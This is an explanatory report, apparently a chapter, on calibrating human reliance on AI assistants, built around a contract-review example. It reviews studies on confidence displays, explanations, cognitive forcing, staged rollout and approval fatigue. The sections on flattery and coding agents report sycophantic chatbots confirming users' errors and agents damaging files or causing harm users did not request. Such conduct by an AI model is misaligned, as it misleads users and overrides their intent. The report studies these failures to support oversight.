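The reviewers slightly under-rely on the assistant according to the upper estimate and over-rely according to the lower one, so the firm can't be sure whether their overall reliance is too low or too high. This hardly matters, because poor discrimination causes about nine-tenths of the loss on both estimates. Telling the reviewers that the assistant struggles with negotiated contracts could help a lot, while telling them to raise or lower their overall trust in it would achieve little.

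Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that over-reliance was the reason the AI's explanations didn't improve results.

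In an earlier hotel review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the participants' answers. An experiment like that can't show much about how well people and AI combine their strengths. The firm can avoid the same mistake by running a small pilot first. If the benchmark is barely above the assistant's own score, the reviewers' judgement can add little.

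Campagner and colleagues object that this approach leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. The reliance level alone does leave this out, but someone who accepts wrong advice and refuses right advice will have a large discrimination loss. A more serious limitation, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method allows only two choices. It doesn't cover a reviewer who rewrites a clause and so chooses neither answer. The method also doesn't show whether poor discrimination comes from misjudging the AI or from misjudging oneself. It has an advantage over RAIR and RSR when errors differ in cost, because the firm can score answers in dollars instead of counting them equally.

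### Whom researchers have studied, and for how long

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers hired online. About 45% of the experiments used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. The stakes were often small too. Schemmer and colleagues paid an extra 12 cents for each correct answer, whereas a contracts reviewer may have to explain a mistake to the head of the department.

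Professionals can behave very differently. Campagner and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of medical diagnosis. The clinicians reading MRI scans scored 6.94 on the measure where the contract reviewers scored 0.28. When they were wrong and the advice was correct, they kept their own answer far more often than they accepted the advice. A warning about over-reliance, based on experiments with crowd workers, would have been wrong for them. The firm should test its own reviewers before deciding whether to address over-reliance or under-reliance.

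Most of the experiments also measured single interactions, and few tracked how reliance changed over time. An afternoon's test on 200 clauses can't show whether reviewers will still read the clauses after six months of mostly correct flags. The firm could repeat a short test every quarter with new clauses and compare the results. The results would also help test models that predict users' trust.

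In almost all the experiments, the tasks had fixed right answers and participants could accept or reject the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have barely explored how to measure appropriate reliance on generative AI, whose output may have no single right version. The firm's lawyers can agree in advance on which clauses are risky. But if the assistant redrafted those clauses, a reviewer might keep half of a suggestion and improve the rest, and neither RAIR nor RSR could describe that decision. The lawyers would have to grade the finished clauses instead, ideally without knowing which ones the assistant had helped to write.

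## Choosing what the system tells its users

The contract reviewers in the test lost accuracy mostly because they followed the assistant on the wrong clauses. A designer can address this before release by changing what appears on the screen, what reviewers must do before they see it, or what they learn in training. A change is likely to help if it makes wrong answers look different from right ones or makes checking easy enough that people do it.

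### Stated overall accuracy

A figure for overall accuracy gives users a starting point before they have any experience of the system. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, had people predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust, and what they observed could change the effect of the stated figure. The stated figure probably matters most, and would do the most harm if misleading, where users rarely see errors, as with missed clauses.

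A single number can mislead even when it is true. In the earlier example with 20 risky clauses in 1,000, the assistant was 90% accurate overall, but an assistant that never flagged anything would have been 98% accurate. The firm should instead tell reviewers that only 18 of 116 flags were right and that the assistant missed two of the 20 risky clauses.

### Confidence for each answer

Reviewers can't use a system's overall accuracy to decide which of its answers to check, but a confidence score for each answer might help. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this by asking people to predict whether someone's income was above $50,000. Seeing the model's confidence helped participants judge when to trust it, but their decisions did not become more accurate. One likely reason is that they knew little that the model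 didn't, so when they doubted it they had no better basis for their own prediction.

A useful score needs two properties. Calibration means that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Researchers often measure miscalibration by sorting answers into bands by confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

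expected calibration error = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose the assistant judges 100 clauses. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 90% and gets 48 of those right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60% and gets 22 right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. If it gave every clause a confidence of 70%, the error would be zero, because it is right on 70 of them. But those scores would be useless for deciding which clauses to check.

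Discrimination is harder to achieve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results for factual questions and finds that the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Some of these results come from older models such as GPT-4, so the firm should measure its own assistant's AUROC.

Imperfect confidence scores can still be useful for payment dates. Suppose 10 of 2,000 dates are wrong, the AUROC is 0.8, and the scores of right and wrong dates follow bell curves of equal width. The 10% of dates with the lowest scores then contain about 4.6 of the 10 errors. The error rate is about 2.3% in that group and 0.3% among the rest. If each check costs $4 and is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 1%, the firm should check only the low-confidence dates. Without scores, it would check none, because the overall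 error rate is 0.5%.

The display backfires if the assistant is confidently wrong about a whole class of cases. For example, the assistant might read the date in the original contract correctly but overlook an amendment that changed it. Reviewers who have learned to check only the marked dates would be less likely to notice the error.

### How the model words its uncertainty

Users of language models seldom see a confidence score, so they have to infer the model's confidence from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. They had 301 participants each read answers to 40 questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they gave to possible answers, distinguished right answers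 from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. For participants who read the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was only about 0.59 to 0.60. These participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the explanations included phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' estimates rose with the certainty expressed. Longer explanations also raised their estimates but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Designers should therefore be wary of long answers that make users more confident without giving them anything they can check.

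Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by selecting trials in which the two already matched, without running a new experiment. In those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Zhang and colleagues encountered the same problem. A contract reviewer is in a better position, because "I am not sure" can prompt them to read the clause.

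Wording may also affect whether people keep using a tool, which is difficult to study in a single session. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, found no field studies among 96 papers on calibrating trust. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, ran a field study with 51 gig drivers, who used a tool that recommended working hours and estimated earnings. The drivers saw one of four versions:

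- average earnings for the week
- average earnings for each day
- a range for the week, from a pessimistic to an optimistic estimate
- the same range with hedged wording, which described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you will earn"

Before using the schedule, drivers who saw the plain range trusted the tool more than those who saw only the weekly average (4.18 versus 3.34 out of 5). Hedging removed this advantage. But over the seven days, drivers who saw the hedged version were about 27 percentage points more likely to keep up their use of the tool than those who saw only the weekly average. Daily estimates had a similar effect.

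This result is encouraging but limited. Chen and colleagues counted drivers as relying on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and completed the next survey. This measure doesn't show whether drivers followed good recommendations and ignored bad ones. Each version had only about 13 drivers, and 33 of the 51 finished. Some of those interviewed focused mostly on the optimistic figure, and one lost trust partly because the pessimistic figure seemed too low. Designers who add a range should check which end people use.

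### When the model should ask or decline

A model can decline to answer when its confidence is low, but if its confidence discriminates poorly between right and wrong answers, it will also withhold many right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives an example in which cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means losing more than half of the valid answers. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would go from 750 right and 250 wrong to at most about 375 right and 20 wrong, and it would decline more than 600. Declining this often could make sense for rare, dangerous questions that a specialist can take over, but in routine work users would lose most of the model's benefit.

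Asking a question is better when the user has a fact that the model lacks. Suppose a contract contains two payment schedules, and the assistant is 70% confident that the first applies. If a wrong date costs $500, guessing costs $150 on average, so the assistant should ask the contract manager even if the question takes $4 of staff time. At 99.5% confidence, guessing costs $2.50 on average, so asking isn't worth the $4. This rule needs well-calibrated confidence, because an overconfident assistant would guess when it should ask.

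### Explanations and the cost of checking

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps. They asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them a fictional model's answer to each question. Half of the answers from the model, called Theta, were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

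| What came with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The high agreement with wrong answers partly reflects the choice of questions, since most people in a pilot answered them wrong without help. But the explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Participants rated the justification for right and wrong answers almost the same, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. When Theta was wrong, an explanation also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

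Explanations that contradicted themselves were an exception. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% when it did not. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had contradictions, and Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. Software that highlights contradictions might help users, but a model that learned to write more consistently without becoming more accurate would remove a useful warning.

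Explanations may fail because checking them takes effort. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people weigh this effort against the benefit of being right, so they are more likely to check an email to their boss than a judgement about the mood of a tweet. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, studied this trade-off with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to check and how much a correct answer paid. Explanations could reduce over-reliance when checking them was much easier than solving the maze.

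If the assistant displays the relevant clause beside each date, a check might cost $1 instead of $4. Under the earlier rule, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile then falls from 1% to 0.25%, so the firm should check every date even if only 0.5% are wrong. By contrast, to judge a paragraph about why an indemnity clause is harmless, a reviewer has to read the clause and know the firm's terms, which is the original task with an extra paragraph to read. A reviewer in a hurry may just judge whether the paragraph sounds competent.

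More detail about how a model works can make its errors harder to catch. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw more of a model's workings became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much information.

### Sources

In the experiment with Theta, sources alone, unlike explanations, both increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people got the question right 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

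The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. If a model invents sources, or links to pages that don't support its answer, people who don't open the links may still find the answer more credible. The designer should therefore display the cited passage beside the answer where possible, and test whether it supports the answer.

Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends partly on how accurate the model is. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, the results from Kim and colleagues imply

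accuracy with sources only = 0.734*a* + 0.318(1 − *a*)

accuracy with both = 0.799*a* + 0.231(1 − *a*)

People would get the same share of answers right with sources alone as with both if the model were right about 57% of the time. Above that, they would get more right with both. With a model that is 90% accurate, they would be right 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone. But they would also accept more of the model's errors with both, so sources alone could still be better if those errors are very serious. The calculation assumes that people would treat a 90% accurate model as they treated Theta, which was right only half the time.

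### Making users think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people can't accept its advice automatically. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms with 199 people: deciding before seeing the advice, waiting for it, and having to request it. People over-relied on the advice less with these designs than with ordinary explanations. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefits were larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

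Later results were mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In another study it cites, partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions worked better. People were also better at judging an assessment when it was phrased as a question than when they were given a causal explanation.

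In Raees and Papangelis's review of experiments, seven studies reported that such measures had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five reported a negative effect and six reported no explicit effect.

| Effect on appropriate reliance | Measures and conditions |
|---|---|
| Positive | Cognitive forcing, second opinions, greater cognitive effort, deductive explanations |
| Negative | Difficult tasks, a poor first impression, self-assessment, domain knowledge |
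| None | Explanations based on examples or on the features behind a prediction, displays of the AI's uncertainty |

The negative group mixes measures that a designer can choose, such as self-assessment, with circumstances, such as a difficult task. Each entry also rests on only a few studies. The summary is a reason to try cognitive forcing before example-based explanations, but not to assume that it will work. The lack of effect from displaying uncertainty is less surprising given the experiments by Zhang and by Steyvers, in which people who doubted the model had no better source of answers. The same display could have a larger effect in an office where reviewers check the contract when the score is low.

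Forcing also takes time, so it should be reserved for work where users need to think anyway. Making the contracts team find each date by hand before seeing the assistant's answer would cost about $4 per date and, at an error rate of 0.5%, prevent at most $2.50 of expected loss. It would also remove most of the reason for having the assistant. A second opinion is worthwhile only if it tends to catch different mistakes, so another copy of the same model would be a poor choice.

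### Training with examples of failure

Training can teach users where a system fails, so that they don't have to judge every answer from scratch. In the test of 200 clauses, the assistant was right in 48 of its 50 disagreements with reviewers over standard contracts, but in only 12 of 30 over negotiated ones. If training taught reviewers to accept the assistant's answer when they disagreed over a standard contract and keep their own when they disagreed over a negotiated one, their accuracy would rise from 76.5% to 83%.

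*Knowing About Knowing* tested a related kind of training with 249 people who solved logic problems with AI advice. Some took a tutorial that showed them how well they had actually done. The tutorial helped people who had overestimated their own ability, who had tended to rely too little on the AI. But it could make reliance less appropriate among people who had underestimated themselves. Giving everyone on the contracts team the same warning could cause the same problem, since some reviewers may already reject too much advice.

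Examples of failure must also be representative. A session with five spectacular mistakes could give reviewers a poor first impression of an assistant that is usually right, while a few easily spotted mistakes could convince them that they will always notice errors. The firm should mix past successes with missed clauses and false alarms, and tell reviewers how common each is. It should also ask them to judge each example before revealing the answer. *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that people retained knowledge only when they considered an AI's recommendations instead of just accepting them.

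### Flattery and agreement

All these measures assume that the model gives its honest best answer. But language models tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users even when criticism would help them more. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) points out that agreement could raise trust because people dislike being contradicted, or lower it because it seems insincere.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 people considered personal conflicts and received replies that either took their side or told them they were wrong. The agreeable replies raised trust by 6% to 9% and willingness to use the model again by 13%. Participants described both kinds of model as objective about equally often. In the live experiment, the researchers told the less agreeable model to treat the user's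 actions as unjustified, so the experiment compared agreeable replies with critical ones rather than neutral ones. Sycophancy is still common. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) tested how a chatbot's agreeableness affects people's work. In the study, 24 students debugged two machine-learning models, one with a chatbot that confirmed their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot, but only about 5% with the agreeable one, which was not clearly different from none. They also spent significantly more time relying on bad advice when using the agreeable chatbot. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and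 reliable, and 71% didn't notice the difference in agreeableness. The sample was small and the agreeable chatbot was deliberately extreme, but the result shows why a satisfaction survey might miss this problem.

The experiment also shows a risk in making people answer first. In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved similarly when students asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, because these revealed little about the students' beliefs. Bo and colleagues therefore had students write down hypotheses and encouraged them to start from these when using the chatbot. If the contract software passes a reviewer's first answer to the assistant, the assistant may simply agree with it. The software should record that answer but hide it from the assistant until the assistant has made its own judgement.

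Telling a system to prioritise accuracy can make it less sycophantic, but users may trust it less. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and then repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. Its final accuracy was 82% when it was told to judge claims on their merits, 60% with no special instruction and 9% when it was told to be highly agreeable. On neutral questions, all versions were about equally accurate. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. The average trust rating was 3.73 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the version with no special instruction.

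Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. Making the model even more agreeable than usual did not significantly raise its ratings, so developers may gain little from it. The developer of the contract assistant should try an accuracy-first instruction with a friendlier tone, and choose between versions by their errors on known clauses as well as by users' ratings. The developer should also test whether the assistant withdraws correct flags when a manager says the clause is fine. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic.

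### A choice for each of the assistant's jobs

| Measure | Payment dates | Clause flags |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy | Error rate for each type of contract | False alarms and missed clauses, reported separately |
| Confidence | A mark on the least certain dates | Only if tests show that it separates right judgements from wrong ones |
| Explanation | None, unless two dates conflict | One line naming the firm's rule that the clause may break |
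| Source | The clause and any amendments, beside the date | The clause, beside the firm's standard wording |
| Effort before advice | None | The reviewer's own reading first, for contracts that need a full reading |
| Training | A few examples of scans and amendments | Practice on past successes, missed clauses and false alarms |

For payment dates, the designer should work on the source display first. If the error rate is 0.5% and the display reduces the cost of a check to $1, the team should check every date. If a check still costs $4, the team should check only the least certain tenth of the dates. The display has to include amendments, because an outdated clause would make a wrong date look right. If the contract is ambiguous, the assistant should show both dates and ask which applies.

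A source or an explanation can help a reviewer reject a false flag, but someone has to read the contract to find a risky clause that the assistant failed to flag. In the earlier example, a lawyer's reading was already worth its cost, so having the lawyer read before seeing the flags adds little expense. It also makes the lawyer less likely to skip the clauses that the assistant passed. After the lawyer has marked the risky clauses, the software can show the assistant's flags and prompt the lawyer to review each disagreement.

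## Widening reliance step by step in early use

A silent test gives the firm an error rate, but the contracts team has not yet relied on the assistant. The firm can then widen its reliance in steps, taking each one only when the results of the previous step justify it.

| Step | What happens to a payment date | What the firm learns |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded but not used | The assistant extracts it in the background while staff enter it by hand | How often the assistant is wrong on the firm's contracts |
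| Every output checked | Staff use it after comparing it with the clause | How often it is wrong in daily use, and how long checks take |
| A sample checked | Staff use it unchecked unless the software picks it at random for a check | Whether the error rate stays low |
| Unattended use within limits | It goes straight into the payment system if the contract meets set conditions | Mostly complaints, late fees and the results of occasional audits |

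The third step is a larger change than it looks. If staff catch 80% of errors when they check every date, 20% get through, but 92% get through when they check only one date in ten. Checking a sample lets the firm estimate the assistant's error rate but barely protects suppliers, so the firm should take this step only if it could accept that error rate with no checks at all.

### How many clean checks are enough

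Suppose the firm will stop checking every date once it is confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, the threshold from the earlier cost comparison. If the error rate is p, the chance that n dates in a row are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n checks without an error, the firm can therefore be 95% confident that

error rate < 3/n

and it needs about 300 clean checks for a limit of 1%. But people miss some errors. If staff catch only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(dn), and with d = 0.8 the firm needs 375 clean checks.

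This rule is strict. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 375 checks without a detected error. But if the firm restarts the count after each error, a bad assistant can pass by luck. One that gets 1.5% of dates wrong has about a 46% chance of a clean run of 375 somewhere in the first 5,000 dates. It is better to keep all the results and extend the test to about 590 checks after one detected error, or 790 after two. Each extension gives the assistant another chance, so one with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass at one of these three points about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

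As in the earlier tests, each check should come from a different contract, so a firm that signs 400 contracts a year would need about 11 months to collect 375 checks. The firm can go faster by running the assistant on old contracts whose payment dates the firm has already confirmed. Each type of contract also needs its own count. If 15% of the contracts are scans, the firm receives 60 scans a year and would need more than six years to collect 375, so it should keep checking scans.

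For clause flags, the firm should count risky clauses, since only these can reveal a miss. In the earlier example, the lawyer caught 60% of the assistant's misses, and the lawyer's reading was worth its cost unless the assistant missed fewer than about 0.8% of risky clauses. The firm would need about 600 risky clauses without a detected miss before dropping that reading. An assistant that misses 10% of risky clauses has almost no chance of passing this test, so a lawyer should keep reading every contract.

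At the third step, the firm must choose how many dates to check. If it checks a share s, and each check has a chance d of catching an error, then on average 1/(sd) errors occur for each one found, whatever the error rate. If the firm checks 5% of dates, 25 errors occur for each one it finds. The 24 it misses cost $500 each, or about $12,000 in total. Checking 20% reduces the expected loss before the first discovery to about $2,600. The firm can therefore set the share by deciding how much it is willing to lose before it finds the first error, which may also be the first sign that it should return to an earlier step.

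### Why trust can grow without evidence

Users form their own opinions from the errors they happen to see. Suppose a user checks 5% of the assistant's dates and catches 80% of the errors among those they check. If 2% of all the dates are wrong, the user finds an average of one error per 1,250 dates (0.05 × 0.02 × 0.8), although about 25 of those dates are wrong. After 500 dates, about ten have been wrong, but there is a 67% chance that the user has found no errors.

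This is selective feedback. The user learns whether an output is correct only by checking it, but may naturally count unchecked outputs as successes. Five hundred dates without apparent trouble can therefore feel like strong evidence even though the user has checked only 25 of them. By the rule above, 25 clean checks rule out only error rates above roughly 15%.

A formula from Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, shows how large the effect could be:

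perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m)/(κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability that people were told to expect at the start, κ is the weight they give that claim, measured in observations, and m is the number of correct outputs out of n. Suppose a user was told that the assistant is 95% reliable and gives this claim the weight of 20 observations. After 1,250 dates, they have checked about 62 and found one error. If they count only the checked dates, they estimate the reliability at 97.6%, close to the true 98%, but if they also count every unchecked date as right, their estimate rises to 99.8%. Trattner proposes the formula for situations in which people always learn whether the system was right, and supports it with simulations rather than an experiment. The second estimate extends the formula to the more common situation in which people don't always find out.

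Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people rely on an AI model with and without feedback. Participants answered difficult questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. The model had always been right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they adopted the accurate model's answer 67% of the time and the inaccurate model's 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

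Reliance in these experiments also tended to start high and fall only when people learned of errors. The main danger of selective feedback may therefore be that it leaves people's initial trust uncorrected. The experiments were an extreme case because the researchers chose questions that people found hard and told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Of the assistant's two jobs, flagging clauses is closer to the condition without feedback.

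Telling users about individual errors may not be enough. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes corrective feedback that often failed to change people's stated beliefs about an AI, and suggests trying summaries of the AI's performance over time. The firm could show the contracts team a running total, such as "400 dates checked this quarter, six wrong". The total should give the number of dates checked, because "six errors in 8,000 dates" would repeat the users' mistake of counting unchecked dates as correct.

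### How reliance on coding agents grows

Much of the evidence on how reliance grows with experience comes from coding agents, AI systems that can write software, run commands and change files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of its own agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

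Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations.

One possible explanation is selection. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted the AI to have more autonomy from the start. Suppose light users always run 15% of their sessions without approvals and heavy users always run 45%. If heavy users make up a sixth of beginners but five sixths of those who reach 750 sessions, the average rises from 20% to 40% even though nobody's behavior has changed. Anthropic could test this by comparing the same accounts at 50 and 750 sessions.

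A survey of 203 users of coding agents makes selection more credible. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked how much autonomy people gave their agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%.

Part of the rise may also come from users finding the setting that turns off approval prompts, as Anthropic acknowledges. When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users started by giving the agent little autonomy, whatever they thought of it. Sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Beginners will therefore approve far fewer actions by hand, even if they trust the agent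 no more than earlier beginners did.

Some of the growth may also be justified if long-standing users are more skilled. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. Each instruction from a novice led to about five agent actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or above. However, a model judged each person's expertise from the transcript, partly by what they asked the agent to verify, so the measure partly reflects how well they supervised the agent.

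The rise in interruptions may not reflect greater vigilance, since experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. In Anthropic's analysis, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The study documents high and possibly growing reliance, but it can't establish over-reliance, because neither approvals nor interruptions show whether the actions users let through were right.

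Other studies over time have had mixed results. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times in six months. Daily AI use rose from 52% of 21 people to 96% of 23, while confidence in their ability to prove answers correct fell on the harder problems. But people joined and left between surveys, and there was no comparison group. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers and instead found a modest shift towards verification. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises data from more than 26,000 users of programming software. Those with AI help ran their code less often per hour. They may have tested it less, or spent more of the hour reading it.

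Lawyers may not come to rely on AI in the same way as programmers. As Anthropic notes, software is unusually easy to test, whereas checking legal work can take a lot of effort.

### Approval fatigue

People also stop checking because they are tired of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users get used to confirmation prompts and start approving actions without scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex.

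They may be, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who rejects all 100, along with 200 harmless requests, approves 97%. So does a reviewer who rejects five harmful requests and 295 harmless ones. When harmful requests are rare, even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything. The comparison with plans doesn't prove it either, because people may reject a safe plan when they prefer another approach.

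Asking people directly provides somewhat better evidence. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. People who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than people who did not (70% versus 43%), so warnings alone may not help. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise developers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue.

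Measuring over-reliance requires planting requests that users should reject. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

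The testers would have added little as a second check on auto mode. They stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%.

With more than 1,000 testers, the gap between people and the automated check can't be due to chance. A more serious doubt is how far the result applies elsewhere. The testers worked in a test environment, where deleting a file wouldn't have harmed them. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also built the automated check and published the result to support making the check the default, so an independent study with different commands would be valuable.

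The decline during sessions is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person before and after 50 prompts. Unless the vendor assigned the timing at random, the group that saw the command late may have included more people who click quickly. Fatigue is still the most likely explanation for much of the decline, but the study doesn't show how fast any one person tires.

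Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The figures also exclude unflagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session.

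People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Those asked to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. But they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and seven of the 18 actions went beyond the task. Some people may also have approved an extra, such as travel insurance, because they wanted it. The result suggests that people can pay attention to a few clear prompts, but it doesn't show that they would stop 60% of dangerous commands in a long coding session.

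More prompts can therefore make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose one system asks a reviewer to approve five actions a day, which include 60% of the harmful ones. An attentive reviewer who stops 80% of those prevents 48% of all harmful actions. If another system asks for approval of all 300 actions, a tired reviewer might stop only 10% of the harmful ones. A sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can act without affecting anything else, can reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

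The wording of the prompts matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, typically showing a command but not its effect on the files. These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often approval works.

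Fatigue can also make the rule for moving up the ladder unreliable. Like the testers, the contracts team sees hundreds of correct dates in a row while it checks every one. If its catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the firm can use 375 clean checks to put an upper bound of 2% on the error rate, and it needs 750 to lower that bound to 1%. The firm should plant a few known errors throughout the period, remove them before any payment goes out, and use the measured catch rate to calculate the bound.

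### Relying on the checker

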